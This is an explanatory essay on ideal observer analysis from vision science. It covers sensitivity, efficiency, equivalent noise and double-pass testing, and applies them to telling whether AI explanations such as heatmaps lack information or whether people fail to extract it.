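# Ideal observer analysis for AI explanations: telling missing information from poor human extraction

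## When an explanation does not help, what could have gone wrong?

Ideal observer analysis is a method from vision science for finding out why people do badly at a task. The researcher works out the best score any decision-maker could reach with the information shown, then compares people's scores with it. Kersten and Mamassian (2009), in *Ideal Observer Theory*, trace the modern form of the method to work on signal detection in the 1950s. Researchers who study explanations of AI systems have begun to borrow it because they keep finding that people do no better at a task after receiving an explanation of a model, and they cannot tell why from the scores alone.

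In this field, an explanation is anything given to a person to convey how or why a model behaves as it does, such as highlighted words in the model's input or a description of a feature inside the model. The reader is whoever receives the explanation and uses it on a task. A human-subject evaluation scores readers on such a task, ideally alongside a comparison group that works without the explanation. The explanation's behavioural value is the change in performance it causes, measured as the difference between the two groups' scores.

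### A score just above chance

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 200 participants. Each participant saw a wavy curve with a heatmap that supposedly marked the stretch behind an AI's decision, and predicted whether the AI would put the curve in Class A or Class B. Researchers call this task, predicting a model's output for a given input, forward simulation. The AI was fictitious and its rule was simple. The researchers started each curve as a random walk, a line that wanders up and down by chance, and added a peak for Class A or a valley for Class B at a random place. A random walk already has peaks and valleys of about the same size, so the added one is hard to see. The heatmap pointed to the place, but the participant still had to see which way the curve bent there. Everyone practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted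 20 more without it.

Participants averaged 0.690 when the heatmap was exactly over the added peak or valley, compared with 0.50 for guessing. For three other groups, the researchers shifted the heatmap sideways so that it overlapped the right stretch by only 85%, 70% or 55%, and these groups averaged 0.625, 0.544 and 0.525. Asking people how well they understood would not have revealed the problem, because 37% of the last group agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

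In that last group, the information may have been missing because the heatmap was too inaccurate for anyone to work out the class from the screen. The remedy would then be a better explanation, and training readers would waste time. Or the screen may have held enough information, but people failed to extract it because they looked in the wrong place or didn't understand what the colours meant. In that case, a more accurate explanation might change little, and the effort should go into a clearer format, more practice, or tools that do part of the reading for people. Baer and colleagues state that their data cannot distinguish between these two possibilities.

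The design offers some hints, and they lean towards failed extraction. Within each group, the displaced heatmap always missed by the same distance, to the left or right at random. A reader who knew this would have only two places to inspect, so even the worst heatmap narrows the search a good deal. But nobody told the participants this, and 20 practice curves may be too few to discover it. The group with perfect heatmaps provides stronger evidence, because 23 of its 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right while others stayed near chance with the same kind of heatmap. Those others cannot have been missing the information. When asked what pattern the AI used, six people in that group described only the coloured areas, not the curve underneath.

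Real models produce similar scores. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), people guessed whether a classifier would call a hotel review genuine or fake. For a simple linear classifier, they guessed right 53.1% of the time with no explanation, and 54.5% after a training phase that highlighted the influential words. The test did not show the highlights, so forgetting may also explain the low score; participants in an earlier study of similar design had complained that they could not retain what they learned. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 370 studies of decisions made with AI help. About half of the studies supplied an explanation, and the explanations brought no significant improvement.

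Sometimes the explanation lacks the information its reader needs. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers a family of methods that score how much each input feature contributed to an output, including two of the most popular, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. The paper proves that, for model classes as rich as neural networks, these methods can fail to improve on random guessing when someone uses them to infer how the model behaves, such as whether it relies on a spurious feature. Where the theorem applies, training readers to interpret the scores will not help.

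### The ideal observer

An ideal observer is a hypothetical decision-maker that performs a given task as well, on average, as the information shown allows. (Moral philosophers use the term for an impartial and fully informed judge, which is unrelated.) It can still be wrong. Suppose a bag is equally likely to hold 70% red balls and 30% blue, or the reverse. Somebody draws nine balls, putting each one back, and writes down the colours in order. The ideal observer guesses that the colour listed most often is the bag's main colour. It is right about 90% of the time, and nobody who sees only the list can do better on average, because the bag's less common colour is sometimes drawn more often.

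Geisler, Burge and colleagues (2014), in *Characterizing the Effects of Stimulus and Neural Variability on Perceptual Performance*, stress that an ideal observer is a benchmark, not a model of how people see. To build one, the researcher first defines the task by specifying what the observer might encounter, which responses it may give and what counts as doing well, and then specifies how the truth gives rise to what the observer sees. This is quick for bags of balls, but nobody can write out all the probabilities for photographs or for explanations of a neural network.

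Researchers then use a model observer instead, a trained or programmed system that does the same task from the same information. Some model observers aim for the ideal score, and others imitate human limitations. *A Hybrid Approach for Approximating the Ideal Observer* draws this distinction for medical imaging. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, applied the idea to AI explanations by training an algorithm to do the reader's task.

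### Why processing cannot add information

Suppose a clerk reads the list of nine colours, writes "six red, three blue" on a card, and passes on only the card. The card is much easier to use than the list, and it omits nothing that would help identify the bag, since the order of the draws has no bearing on which bag it was. But if the clerk works from the list alone, the best guesser cannot do better with any card the clerk writes than with the list, because anyone who has the list could write the card themselves. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality.

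Processing can make a medical image look better while making it less useful for diagnosis. Yu, Rahman and colleagues (2023), in *Need for Objective Task-based Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based Denoising Methods*, tested a neural network that removed noise from heart scans of simulated patients, taken at 5% to 20% of the normal radiation dose. The cleaned images scored far better than the noisy ones on the usual measures of similarity to a normal-dose scan. But a model observer detected regions of poor blood supply no better in the cleaned images, and often did worse. The network had smoothed away part of the average difference between hearts with and without a defect.

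Software typically computes an AI explanation from the model's input and output. Guo and colleagues prove that such an explanation adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has both and knows how they relate to the truth. Anyone who expects it to help people is therefore assuming that people leave some of the available information unused and that the explanation will help them use it. This assumption is often reasonable, since most people would get more from the card than from the list.

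The proof only works if the clerk uses the list alone. A clerk who had looked into the bag could write a card that is more useful than the list. Baer and colleagues' heatmaps added information in this way, because the researchers drew them from their own record of where they had put the peak or valley, a location nobody could read off the curve with certainty. Explanations of an unfamiliar model can also add information, since the software that produces them has run the model and the reader has not.

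Whether a card loses information also depends on the question. If the clerk writes only "mostly red", someone who must name the bag loses nothing and is still right about 90% of the time, but someone who must decide how much to bet loses a lot. Five reds out of nine make the red bag 70% likely and nine out of nine make it all but certain, yet the card is the same in both cases. So in ideal observer analysis, "information" always means information about a named target for a named task. Myers (2000), in *Ideal Observer Models of Visual Signal Detection*, requires the task and the observer to be named before any imaging system can be evaluated.

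In the hotel review study, for example, Arora and colleagues also asked participants to edit reviews to lower the classifier's confidence in its verdict. With the linear classifier, participants who had trained with highlights lowered it by 8.9 percentage points at test, while the comparison group lowered it by 5.9. The same highlights had barely helped participants guess the verdict.

### Four ways the comparison can come out

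Once the target and task are fixed, the researcher can compare a person's score with the ideal observer's. In the table below, success means a score clearly above what base rates alone would allow.

| Person | Ideal observer | What this suggests | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The information was there and people could use it | Test a group without the explanation, to see whether the explanation did the work |
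| Fails | Fails | The information was missing | Change the explanation |
| Fails | Succeeds | The information was there and people failed to extract it | Change the format, train the readers or give them tools |
| Appears to beat the "ideal" | Scores lower than the person | The ideal was misspecified, or the person knew something it did not | Rebuild the ideal |

Gold, Bennett and Sekuler (1999), in *Identification of band-pass filtered letters and faces by human and ideal observers*, explain the two kinds of failure with an imaginary experiment. People see two sets of face photographs, filtered so that only fine detail remains. They can name the faces in one set but score near chance on the other. The filter may have left the faces in the difficult set almost identical, in which case an ideal observer would also do poorly on them. Or the differences may have survived, but people could not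 use them. Their real experiment found this second kind of failure. They filtered the faces of ten people, all well known to the observers, into narrow bands of detail from coarse to fine. The observers could not identify the faces in any band, except that one person managed a single band and another managed two. The ideal observer could identify them in every band.

Myers says an engineer can respond to a gap like that by redesigning the system to suit people, assisting the person, or having a machine do the reading. Most real gaps are less extreme, and vision scientists measure them in terms of efficiency, where 100% means that the person matches the ideal observer.

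Both kinds of failure are easy to misread. When the person and the ideal observer both fail, we can conclude that information is missing only if the observer is truly ideal. A trained model observer may fail because it is a poor model, and a better one might find what it missed. When only the ideal observer succeeds, it may have had an unfair advantage. *Optimality of Human Contour Integration* describes a comparison in which people searched for hidden contours. For every image, the ideal observer used the exact settings that had generated the contour, while people did not know which kind of contour to expect. This difference explained much more of the performance gap than random noise in people's decisions did. The displaced heatmaps would raise the same problem, since an ideal observer that knew how far they were displaced would outscore people partly for that reason.

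By definition, no one can outperform a true ideal observer on average. But Kersten and Mamassian point out that many "ideals" rest on simplified assumptions about how the data arise, because the true ideal is too hard to calculate. If a person outscores one of these, one of its assumptions is wrong. In *Evidence for a Global Sampling Process in Extraction of Summary Statistics*, Tokita, Ueda and Ishiguchi (2016) built three rival "ideal" observers for judging the average size of a set of dots, one of which looked at no more than four dots. They treated human efficiency above 100% as a sign that a model had the process wrong, and they rejected the four-dot account.

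The other possibility is that the person has private information. A clinician can look at the patient, while the model has only the recorded data. To check for this, Guo and colleagues suggest giving the ideal decision-maker both the recorded data and the decisions that people made without the explanation. If its best score rises, those decisions contained information that the data lacked, and people's performance should be judged against the higher score.

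## How does vision science measure how well people use available information?

To calculate a person's efficiency, vision scientists first measure how well the person and the ideal observer can each tell one case from another. They use a measure called sensitivity, or d′ ("d prime"), rather than percent correct, because percent correct also depends on how readily someone says yes.

### Sensitivity and the ideal decision rule

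Suppose a technician has to decide from 36 temperature readings whether a machine is faulty. Sound machines average 50 degrees and faulty ones average 52. Individual readings vary independently around the machine's average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 degrees, so a single reading is of little use. The mean of all 36 readings varies much less, with a standard deviation of 6 divided by the square root of 36, which is 1 degree.

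The mean therefore comes from one of two bell curves, centred on 50 and 52, each with a standard deviation of 1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres divided by that standard deviation, so here it is 2. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, applies the same picture to someone trying to tell whether a person is approaching on a foggy street at night. Footsteps, a trace of perfume and a vague outline combine into a single strength of evidence, which varies between occasions but is usually higher when someone is there.

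The ideal observer compares likelihoods, which are the heights of the two curves at the observed value. For a bell curve, the likelihood is proportional to exp(−(x − μ)²/2σ²), where x is the value, μ the centre and σ the standard deviation. If the mean reading is 51.5, this expression equals 0.88 for the faulty curve and 0.32 for the sound one. Faulty machines produce such a reading 2.7 times as often as sound ones, so the ideal observer says "faulty". The curves cross halfway between their centres, so it says "faulty" whenever the mean is above 51. This rule is right 84% of the time, because 51 is one standard deviation from either centre.

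Bayes' rule shows why nothing can beat this. The odds that the machine is faulty, given the reading, equal the likelihood ratio times the odds before the reading. When sound and faulty machines are equally common, the state with the larger likelihood is also the more probable one, and picking the more probable state for every reading gives the fewest mistakes. If only one machine in ten is faulty, the likelihood ratio has to exceed 9 before "faulty" becomes the better guess, which moves the cut-off from 51 to about 52.1. If missing a fault is also nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off returns to 51. Landy notes that airport baggage screeners and radiologists face both pressures, since their targets are rare and a miss can be disastrous.

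Moving the cut-off changes how often the technician says "faulty" but does not change d′. Researchers can therefore estimate a person's d′ from two proportions: hits, which are the faults the person reports, and false alarms, which are the sound machines the person calls faulty. ASA Standards gives the formula as d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms), where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A technician with 69% hits and 31% false alarms has z values of 0.5 and −0.5, so d′ is 1. A very cautious colleague with 16% hits and 2.3% false alarms has z values of −1 and −2, so d′ is again 1, although the colleague judges 57% of the machines correctly and the technician 69%.

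### Three ways to calculate efficiency

Efficiency is the squared ratio of the two sensitivities:

efficiency = (d′ of the person ÷ d′ of the ideal observer)²

The technician's efficiency is (1 ÷ 2)², or 25%. This is a much bigger shortfall than the percentages correct suggest, 69% against 84%.

The ratio is squared because d′ grows with the square root of the number of readings. If an ideal observer saw only 9 of the 36 readings, their mean would have a standard deviation of 6 ÷ 3 = 2, and the observer's d′ would be 1, the same as the technician's. Nine is 25% of 36, so efficiency is also the share of the available samples that an ideal observer would need to do as well as the person.

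Many experimenters instead fix a level of performance and measure how strong the signal must be for the observer to reach it. That strength is the observer's threshold. They usually state thresholds as energy, which rises with the square of signal strength. *Why use noise?* (Pelli and Farell, 1999) defines a picture's energy as its squared contrast added up over its area. If the technician's d′ rises in proportion to the temperature difference, the technician needs a difference of 4 degrees to reach a d′ of 2, which the ideal observer reaches with 2 degrees. The squares are 16 and 4, so the ideal observer needs 25% of the energy that the technician needs.

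*Human Efficiency for Recognizing 3-D Objects in Luminance Noise* (Tjan, Braje and colleagues, 1995) shows that the same equivalence holds for pictures. It treats a picture with M pixels as a point in M-dimensional space, with one dimension for each pixel's contrast. Random noise spreads each point into a cloud, and the observer makes mistakes where the clouds overlap. If an observer uses only m pixels, picked at random, the squared distance between two clouds shrinks to m/M of its full value on average. To restore the distance, the experimenter has to multiply the energy by M/m, so the ratio of threshold energies is m/M, the share of pixels used.

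The three calculations can give different results for people, because a person's d′ may not rise in proportion to signal strength. Some observers ignore weak signals almost entirely, then improve quickly as signals get stronger. Researchers therefore have to report the performance level at which they measured efficiency.

### From Fisher's statistics to Barlow's dots

Tjan and colleagues trace the concept of efficiency to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who used it in 1925 to compare ways of estimating a quantity from a sample. The median of a large bell-shaped sample is only as precise as the mean of about 64% of that sample, so using the median in effect discards about a third of the data.

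Vision scientists came to the ideal observer through the physics of light. Photons arrive at random moments, so even a steady lamp delivers a varying number of them, and no eye or instrument can detect a faint extra spot with certainty. As Geisler (1989) recounts in *Sequential Ideal-Observer Analysis of Visual Discriminations*, de Vries and Rose calculated in the 1940s that the intensity of the weakest spot the best possible detector can detect grows with the square root of the background's intensity. Engineers studying signals in noisy communication channels then developed the general theory in the 1950s.

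Wilson Tanner and Theodore Birdsall defined both d′ and efficiency in a 1958 paper on hearing. They defined the square of d′ as the signal-to-noise ratio an ideal observer would need to do as well as the person. Gold, Abbey and colleagues (2009), in *Ideal Observers and Efficiency*, write that the method has stayed essentially the same since.

Ideal observer analysis caught on more slowly in vision research than one might expect. Geisler thinks this was partly because ideal observers predicted human performance badly, and people naturally ignore theories that don't fit the data. But an ideal observer is a benchmark, so people's failure to match it doesn't refute it. Geisler argues that a bad fit is as useful as a good one because it shows that something after the stage under study loses a lot of information.

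In the late 1970s, Horace Barlow and colleagues applied the measure to patterns of random dots. Dots suit the method because the experimenter sets the probabilities that determine their positions and can calculate how much evidence each display contains. Barlow (1980), in *The absolute efficiency of perceptual decisions*, asked whether perception is so stable because its mechanisms are too crude to respond to chance fluctuations, or because they weigh the evidence well and block unreliable messages. People detected mirror symmetry among otherwise random dots with an efficiency of up to 50%, which is hard to reconcile with crude mechanisms. Van Meeteren and Barlow (1981), in *The statistical efficiency for detecting sinusoidal modulation of average dot density*, varied the density of dots to form faint bars. Efficiency again reached 50% for a single bar, but fell as they added bars.

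### Why the ideal observer has to make mistakes

If the ideal observer never makes a mistake, its d′ is infinite and everyone else's efficiency is zero. Someone who gets 95% right would then have the same efficiency as someone who gets 55% right. Tjan and colleagues therefore state that researchers can measure efficiency only if something limits the ideal observer's performance.

Letters and photographs on a bright screen don't limit the ideal observer's performance the way random dots do. In *Object Spatial Frequencies, Retinal Spatial Frequencies, Noise, and the Efficiency of Letter Discrimination*, Parish and Sperling (1991) tested computer programs that approximated the ideal observer on blurred capital letters. Without visual noise, a random speckle like that of an untuned television, the programs identified every letter, even when the blur left people guessing. Experimenters therefore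 add noise until the ideal observer also starts to make mistakes.

Pelli and Farell recommend measuring one threshold on a blank background and another in noise strong enough to at least double the threshold energy, but not so strong that it hides the target. Strong noise also drowns out most of the variability inside the person, which would otherwise lower their measured efficiency.

Researchers can limit the ideal observer in other ways. Tjan and colleagues mention a study of wire-like shapes in which the viewpoint was uncertain and the corners of each object moved at random. The kind of uncertainty to add depends on what the researcher wants to learn, because an efficiency measured with one kind may not hold for another.

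### Letters and faces in noise

The face experiment by Gold and colleagues shows what the measure adds, because it also included ten capital letters for comparison. The faces were those of five men and five women from the observers' department, without glasses or make-up and with their hair held back by a cap. The researchers cropped each photograph to the same size of oval and evened out the overall amount of coarse and fine detail across the ten faces, and did the same for the letters. This removed cues that could have let observers choose the right answer without recognising the face or letter.

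They then filtered the pictures by spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles that fit into the height of the object. Low frequencies carry the blurry overall shape of a face, and high frequencies carry its fine lines. In one set of conditions, they kept only a one-octave band of each picture, in which the highest frequency is twice the lowest. They used seven of these bands, centred on frequencies from 1.1 to 70 cycles per object. In another set, they used two-octave bands.

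On each trial an observer saw one picture under flickering noise for less than half a second, picked the matching item from ten small unfiltered pictures, and heard whether the choice was right. The threshold was the contrast energy at which the observer got 67% right, equivalent to a d′ of 2 with ten options. The ideal observer had exact copies of the ten filtered pictures. It multiplied the noisy image by each copy, pixel by pixel, added up the products, and chose the copy with the highest total. For pictures of equal energy in this kind of noise, that copy also has the highest likelihood.

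With one-octave bands, both human observers could identify the letters in every band except the finest, and their efficiency hardly changed across the middle of the range. With faces, each failed in at least five of the seven bands, while the ideal observer succeeded in all seven.

The faces contained less information than the letters. In the coarser bands and in the unfiltered pictures, the ideal observer needed about three to ten times as much energy for faces as for letters. Gold and colleagues therefore checked whether people used both equally well and failed on faces only because the monitor could not show enough contrast. They multiplied each person's letter threshold by the ideal observer's face-to-letter energy ratio to get the face threshold that person would have had with equal efficiency. It was always within the monitor's range. They also removed the noise and showed one observer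 the faces at full contrast, and that observer still scored near chance in most bands. They concluded that the limit lay in how people process faces.

Widening the bands to two octaves helped, and all three people who did this version could name faces in every band except the coarsest. Their efficiency was highest in the band centred on 6.2 cycles per face, at 0.3% to 1.5%, which was close to the efficiency for unfiltered faces. In finer bands, efficiency dropped to between a third and a sixteenth of the peak.

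The conclusion about processing seems sound if "processing" includes what people had learned. The ideal observer had perfect copies of the filtered faces, while the human observers had a lifetime of seeing normal faces and only about 120 trials per threshold with filtered ones. The researchers grant that unfamiliarity may account for some of the difference between faces and letters. To test whether people had trouble matching the filtered faces to the unfiltered ones on the response screen, they let one observer choose from filtered pictures instead. The observer improved slightly, but by about as much with unfiltered faces, so the gain probably came from practice.

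### Why raw scores mislead

Tjan and colleagues asked two practised observers, both members of the research team, to recognise a wedge, a cone, a cylinder and a pyramid in static visual noise. Each object appeared in four styles and from eight viewpoints. The observers handled cardboard models of the objects beforehand. The researchers measured how much contrast the observers needed to identify 79% of the objects correctly.

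| Style of picture | Contrast people needed | Average efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Shaded object | Lower | 3.3% |
| Large silhouette | Lower | 4.5% |
| Line drawing | About twice as high | 2.7% |
| Small silhouette | About twice as high | 7.8% |

People had similarly high contrast thresholds for line drawings and small silhouettes, but they used the information in small silhouettes best of all the styles and the information in line drawings worst. The ideal observer needed about the same energy for small silhouettes as for large ones. Because a small silhouette has only about a tenth of the area, it takes roughly three times the contrast to supply that energy. People needed only about twice the contrast, so they used the information in small silhouettes better than in large ones. The ideal observer needed less energy for line drawings than for any other style, which means the drawings contained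 the most information for their energy, but people left most of it unused. The ideal observer's result is surprising because a shaded picture appears to contain everything in the drawing and more. Tjan and colleagues explain that shading lowers the contrast at the edges, which distinguish the objects.

Parish and Sperling found a similar reversal with letters. They filtered the 26 capitals into two-octave bands, added noise filtered in the same way, and had people view them from distances between 12 centimetres and 3.84 metres. Distance changes the size of the image on the retina but not the information in the picture, so it could affect only how well people use that information. Viewing distance made almost no difference. Some observers did slightly better with fine detail from the farthest position, probably because distance blurred the edges of the screen's square pixels, and one of them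 improved about as much by squinting.

The band did matter. Human efficiency was highest in a fairly coarse band, centred on about 1.5 cycles per letter, where it averaged 42%, and it fell to about 10% in the finest band. People tolerated the most noise in the finest band, but a band two octaves wide contains many more separate frequencies at the fine end than at the coarse end. The ideal observer therefore improved there too, and by more than people did, so people's higher noise tolerance does not show that human vision is best suited to fine detail in letters.

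The 42% is approximate because Parish and Sperling could not calculate the ideal observer's score. Scaling the pictures for the display made the mathematics intractable. Instead, they built one program that must do slightly better than the ideal, because it received information about each picture that an observer would have to estimate, and another that must do slightly worse. They assumed the ideal lay midway between the two. The signal-to-noise ratios the programs needed differed by a factor of about two, and efficiency depends on the square of that ratio, so the true figure could be up to about twice or half as large, though it is more certain that efficiency peaks in the coarse band.

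Efficiency can also vary much less than raw scores do. Pelli and Farell report thresholds for letters that differed in size by a factor of 600. The energy people needed without noise varied about ten-thousandfold, while their efficiency varied only fivefold.

In the heatmap experiment by Baer and colleagues, an ideal observer would also have done worse with the displaced heatmaps, so people's lower accuracy alone cannot show that they read those heatmaps less well than the accurate ones.

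### What a low efficiency leaves open

Two technicians can both have an efficiency of 25% for different reasons. One looks at only nine of the 36 readings and averages them perfectly. The other averages all 36 but misremembers the result by an amount that varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 1.7. Both have a d′ of 1, but to improve, the first needs to look at more readings and the second needs to write down the average.

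*Ideal Observers and Efficiency* treats an efficiency below 100% only as evidence that information was lost somewhere between the display and the response. Some of that loss may occur in the eye. *An image reconstruction framework for characterizing initial visual encoding* lists blur in the eye's optics, the limited number of light-sensitive cells and noise in their responses, all of which reduce the information before any decision begins.

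Gold and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap between faces and letters, but mostly ruled them out. People detected the presence of filtered faces and letters about equally well, so visibility was not the cause. The pattern remained when the faces were given the letters' mix of frequencies and orientations, and when the letters were given the faces' mix. In simulations, small random errors in the position or size of the ideal observer's stored copies did not produce the pattern either. The most promising simulation used only 2% of the pixels, which for faces all lay around the eyes, and added a slight position error. Like people, it failed with faces in the coarse bands but not with letters. But it was two to five times more efficient with faces than with letters overall, whereas people were about equally efficient with both when the pictures were unfiltered.

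Human efficiency may also be low partly because the ideal observer uses information that people do not. In the experiment with solid objects, the ideal observer was given the exact pixels the target would occupy. Tjan and colleagues repeated the test with small silhouettes that could appear in any of 1,000 positions. The ideal observer then needed twice as much energy, while people needed no more than before, so human efficiency doubled even though people's performance had not improved.

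The type of noise can have an even larger effect. The letter efficiencies that Gold and colleagues first measured never rose above about 1.5%, far below the 42% that Parish and Sperling reported. When Gold's team replaced the flickering noise with a still pattern, letter efficiency rose three- to ninefold, to as much as 8%. An ideal observer combines every frame of flickering noise perfectly, so it gains much more from the changes between frames than people do. The switch made almost no difference for faces.

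## How do vision scientists locate the step at which information is lost?

A researcher cannot use efficiency alone to distinguish the hasty technician in the last example, who averages only nine of the 36 readings, from the forgetful one, who misremembers the average of all 36. The researcher has to change the task and see how each technician's performance responds. Vision scientists do this by adding noise, repeating items, giving the ideal observer human limits, or having a computer do part of the task.

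### Adding noise to measure noise

Suppose the researcher can make the temperature readings more or less variable. At each level, the researcher finds the technician's threshold, the smallest difference between faulty and sound machines that gives a d′ of 1. Since d′ is that difference divided by the standard deviation of the technician's final estimate, the squared threshold equals the variance of the estimate. For the hasty technician, this is the variance of a single reading divided by 9. For the forgetful one, it is the variance of a single reading divided by 36, plus 3 for the memory error (1.7 squared). The squared thresholds are then:

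| Variance of a single reading | Ideal observer | Hasty technician | Forgetful technician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 36 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 144 | 4 | 16 | 7 |

The technicians tie only in the middle row, which is the original example. Plotting each column against the variance of the readings gives a straight line. The hasty technician's line starts at zero and rises four times as steeply as the ideal observer's. The forgetful technician's line is parallel to the ideal observer's but starts at 3.

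The slope gives the sampling efficiency, which is the share of the available information an observer uses after we allow for internal noise. It equals the ideal observer's slope divided by the technician's, so it is 25% for the hasty technician and 100% for the forgetful one. The starting height gives the internal noise, which is the variability within the observer that makes responses to the same item differ. Researchers usually state it as equivalent noise, the amount of noise that, if added to the display, would have the same effect on an observer with no internal noise. For the forgetful technician this is 108, because 108 divided by 36 is 3.

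Pelli and Farell write the same line for pictures as

E = (D ÷ η) × (N + Nₑ)

where E is the person's threshold energy, N the strength of the noise on the screen, Nₑ the equivalent noise and η the sampling efficiency. D is the signal-to-noise ratio at which the ideal observer reaches the same level of performance. The two thresholds they recommend measuring, without noise and in strong noise, are enough to fix the line. Pelli and Farell know of no exception to the straight line when the noise is white, meaning equally strong at every level of detail.

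In Pelli and Farell's measurements with letters, letter size had a far larger effect on the energy people needed without noise than on their efficiency, so most of the effect on energy must have come through equivalent noise. Equivalent noise was constant for letters smaller than one degree, about the width of a little finger at arm's length, and grew with the letter's area above that size. They attribute the constant part to the random arrival of photons and the growing part to noise in the visual cortex.

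The two quantities can also change separately. When one observer only had to detect a letter, not name it, efficiency fell to a tenth while equivalent noise stayed about the same. When letters appeared away from the centre of gaze, equivalent noise rose and efficiency stayed the same, except for letters near the smallest size people could read.

Researchers can also add noise other than visual static. *Visual Perceptual Learning of Form–Motion Integration* (Donato, Contillo and colleagues, 2024) varied the scatter in the orientations of pairs of dots to test whether eight training sessions reduced people's internal noise or improved their sampling. Training affected sampling efficiency differently for the practised pattern and a similar unpractised one. This evidence is weak because the researchers excluded two people who had not learned, leaving only ten, and had to correct for an error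 in the procedure that set the difficulty.

### When something else looks like noise

The equivalent-noise method assumes that the observer's internal response grows in proportion to the signal. Suppose the forgetful technician gets a new display that halves every temperature difference. The memory error is now twice as large relative to the displayed differences, so the technician's line starts at 12 instead of 3 but keeps the same slope. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the technician's memory had got worse.

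Baldwin, Baker and Hess (2016), in *What Do Contrast Threshold Equivalent Noise Studies Actually Measure?*, argue that human vision creates the same illusion. Many studies suggest that the visual system's response rises faster and faster at low contrast and levels off at high contrast. A common formula for it is

response = cᵖ ÷ (z + c^q)

where c is the contrast and p and q set the shape of the curve. The constant z represents suppression within the visual system. Raising z weakens the response to faint patterns much more than the response to strong ones, so it can raise the threshold on a blank background while hardly affecting the threshold in strong noise. More internal noise would do the same.

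Baldwin and colleagues tested this using the fact that people need more contrast to see fine stripes than coarse ones. Pelli's doctoral thesis had attributed the difference to higher internal noise and lower efficiency for fine stripes. Five experienced observers, including two of the researchers, saw two brief flashes of a striped patch and chose the one with more contrast. In one experiment, the researchers created external noise by adding a different random amount of contrast to each flash.

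In the other experiment, they added the same fixed amount of contrast to both flashes. If responses were proportional to contrast, the added contrast would cancel out when the observer compared the flashes, and the threshold would stay the same. But in such experiments, people usually get better at the comparison when the added contrast is itself just visible, which suggests that their response is accelerating there. These experiments therefore reveal the shape of the response curve. Baldwin and colleagues found that a change in z, with no change in internal noise, could explain why fine stripes were harder to see. Blur in the eye's optics accounted for part of the change in z.

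One reply to this objection is the perceptual template model, which includes the curve as well as internal noise that grows with the contrast of the display. It became popular because it corrects two errors in the straight-line model, which overestimates how consistently people answer repeated items and underestimates how steeply their accuracy rises as the signal gets stronger.

Baldwin and colleagues doubt that the extra noise exists, since another study measured internal noise at several contrasts and found no increase. They blame the static used in most experiments, which contains detail at every scale and so also stimulates parts of the visual system that do not respond to the target. These parts suppress the ones that do. Randomly varying the target's own contrast avoids this problem, and earlier experiments that did this confirmed both predictions of the straight-line model.

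But these random changes have the same shape as the target, so they can't be used to test whether people are looking at the wrong parts of a picture. Baldwin and colleagues' observers came close to ideal efficiency, which is consistent with the efficiency of around 10% that Pelli and Farell report for letters in static, where looking in the wrong place worsens performance.

Pelli and Farell also suggest that researchers can ignore the theory and treat the two numbers as just a convenient description of performance. Baldwin and colleagues' objection doesn't affect that use, but it does undermine the inference from high equivalent noise to a more variable nervous system. They say clinical studies often make this inference without considering the alternative. To support it, we need evidence that the person's responses actually vary.

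### Showing the same item twice

In double-pass testing, researchers present the same items twice, with identical noise, and count how often the person gives the same answer. If the hasty technician always uses the same nine readings, the two answers will always agree, even when they are wrong. The forgetful technician's answers will agree only 64% of the time, not much more than the 57% expected from two unrelated answers that are each right 69% of the time.

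Neri (2018), in *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations*, used the procedure with rows of 13 bars of random brightness. Observers saw two rows and, in the basic version of the task, chose the one whose middle bar had extra brightness. In the double-pass blocks of 50 trials, the last 25 repeated the first 25 in a new order. Neri then fitted a model in which the answer depends on whether

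evidence in the display + internal noise

is above or below zero. The evidence is the same both times, while the internal noise is a fresh draw from a bell curve. The proportion of correct answers and the proportion of matching answers together determine how large the noise must be.

Neri expresses internal noise as its standard deviation divided by that of the evidence. For the forgetful technician, this ratio would be 1.7. Across more than 65,000 trials in double-pass blocks, the ratio was higher at low contrast. The ratio can rise because the observer has become more variable or because the display's noise has less effect, so it does not directly measure how variable the nervous system is.

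*Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning* (Pilipenko, McGowan and Samaha, 2026) combined double-pass testing with recordings of the alpha rhythm, a brain wave of about ten cycles per second. Six observers each completed 6,020 trials, reporting whether a display of noise contained a faint striped patch. Their d′ averaged 1.54 and was about 0.21 higher at the best point of the alpha cycle than at the worst.

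The rhythm might have amplified the signal or reduced internal noise at the best points in its cycle. Amplification would have raised both hits and false alarms, but hits rose while false alarms fell, as expected if noise was lower. Observers also gave the same answer to identical displays one to two percentage points more often when both displays came in the better half of the cycle. This effect is small, but it also supports the noise explanation.

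Double-pass testing measures how much of the error is random but doesn't identify which step produces it. If the hasty technician picks a new set of nine readings each time, the two answers agree about 64% of the time, the same as the forgetful technician's, even though the hasty technician's problem is still the 27 unused readings. The equivalent-noise method would distinguish the two technicians. Answers can also agree for reasons unrelated to the item, since a person who always answers "left" gives the same answer every time. Neri checked for this by adding a preference for one answer to the model and recalculating the internal noise. The new estimates correlated with the old ones at about 0.8.

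When errors do repeat, researchers can look for the cause in the items. A classification image compares the random noise on trials where the person said "yes" with the noise on trials where they said "no". Any part of the display that differs between the two sets influenced the answers. If the hasty technician always used the same nine readings, those nine would stand out and the other 27 would average out. Pilipenko and colleagues used classification images to show that, at the best points of the alpha rhythm, observers' answers depended more narrowly on the target's own orientation and stripe width. The method needs a lot of data, though. Neri collected at least about 11,000 trials per observer in each version of the task.

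### Giving the ideal observer human limits

Researchers can also give the ideal observer a human limitation and have it perform as well as that limitation allows. If it receives only the hasty technician's nine readings, its d′ falls from 2 to 1, and the technician's efficiency relative to it rises from 25% to 100%. *Ideal Observers and Efficiency* uses this rise to measure how much the limitation contributes to the gap between human and ideal performance.

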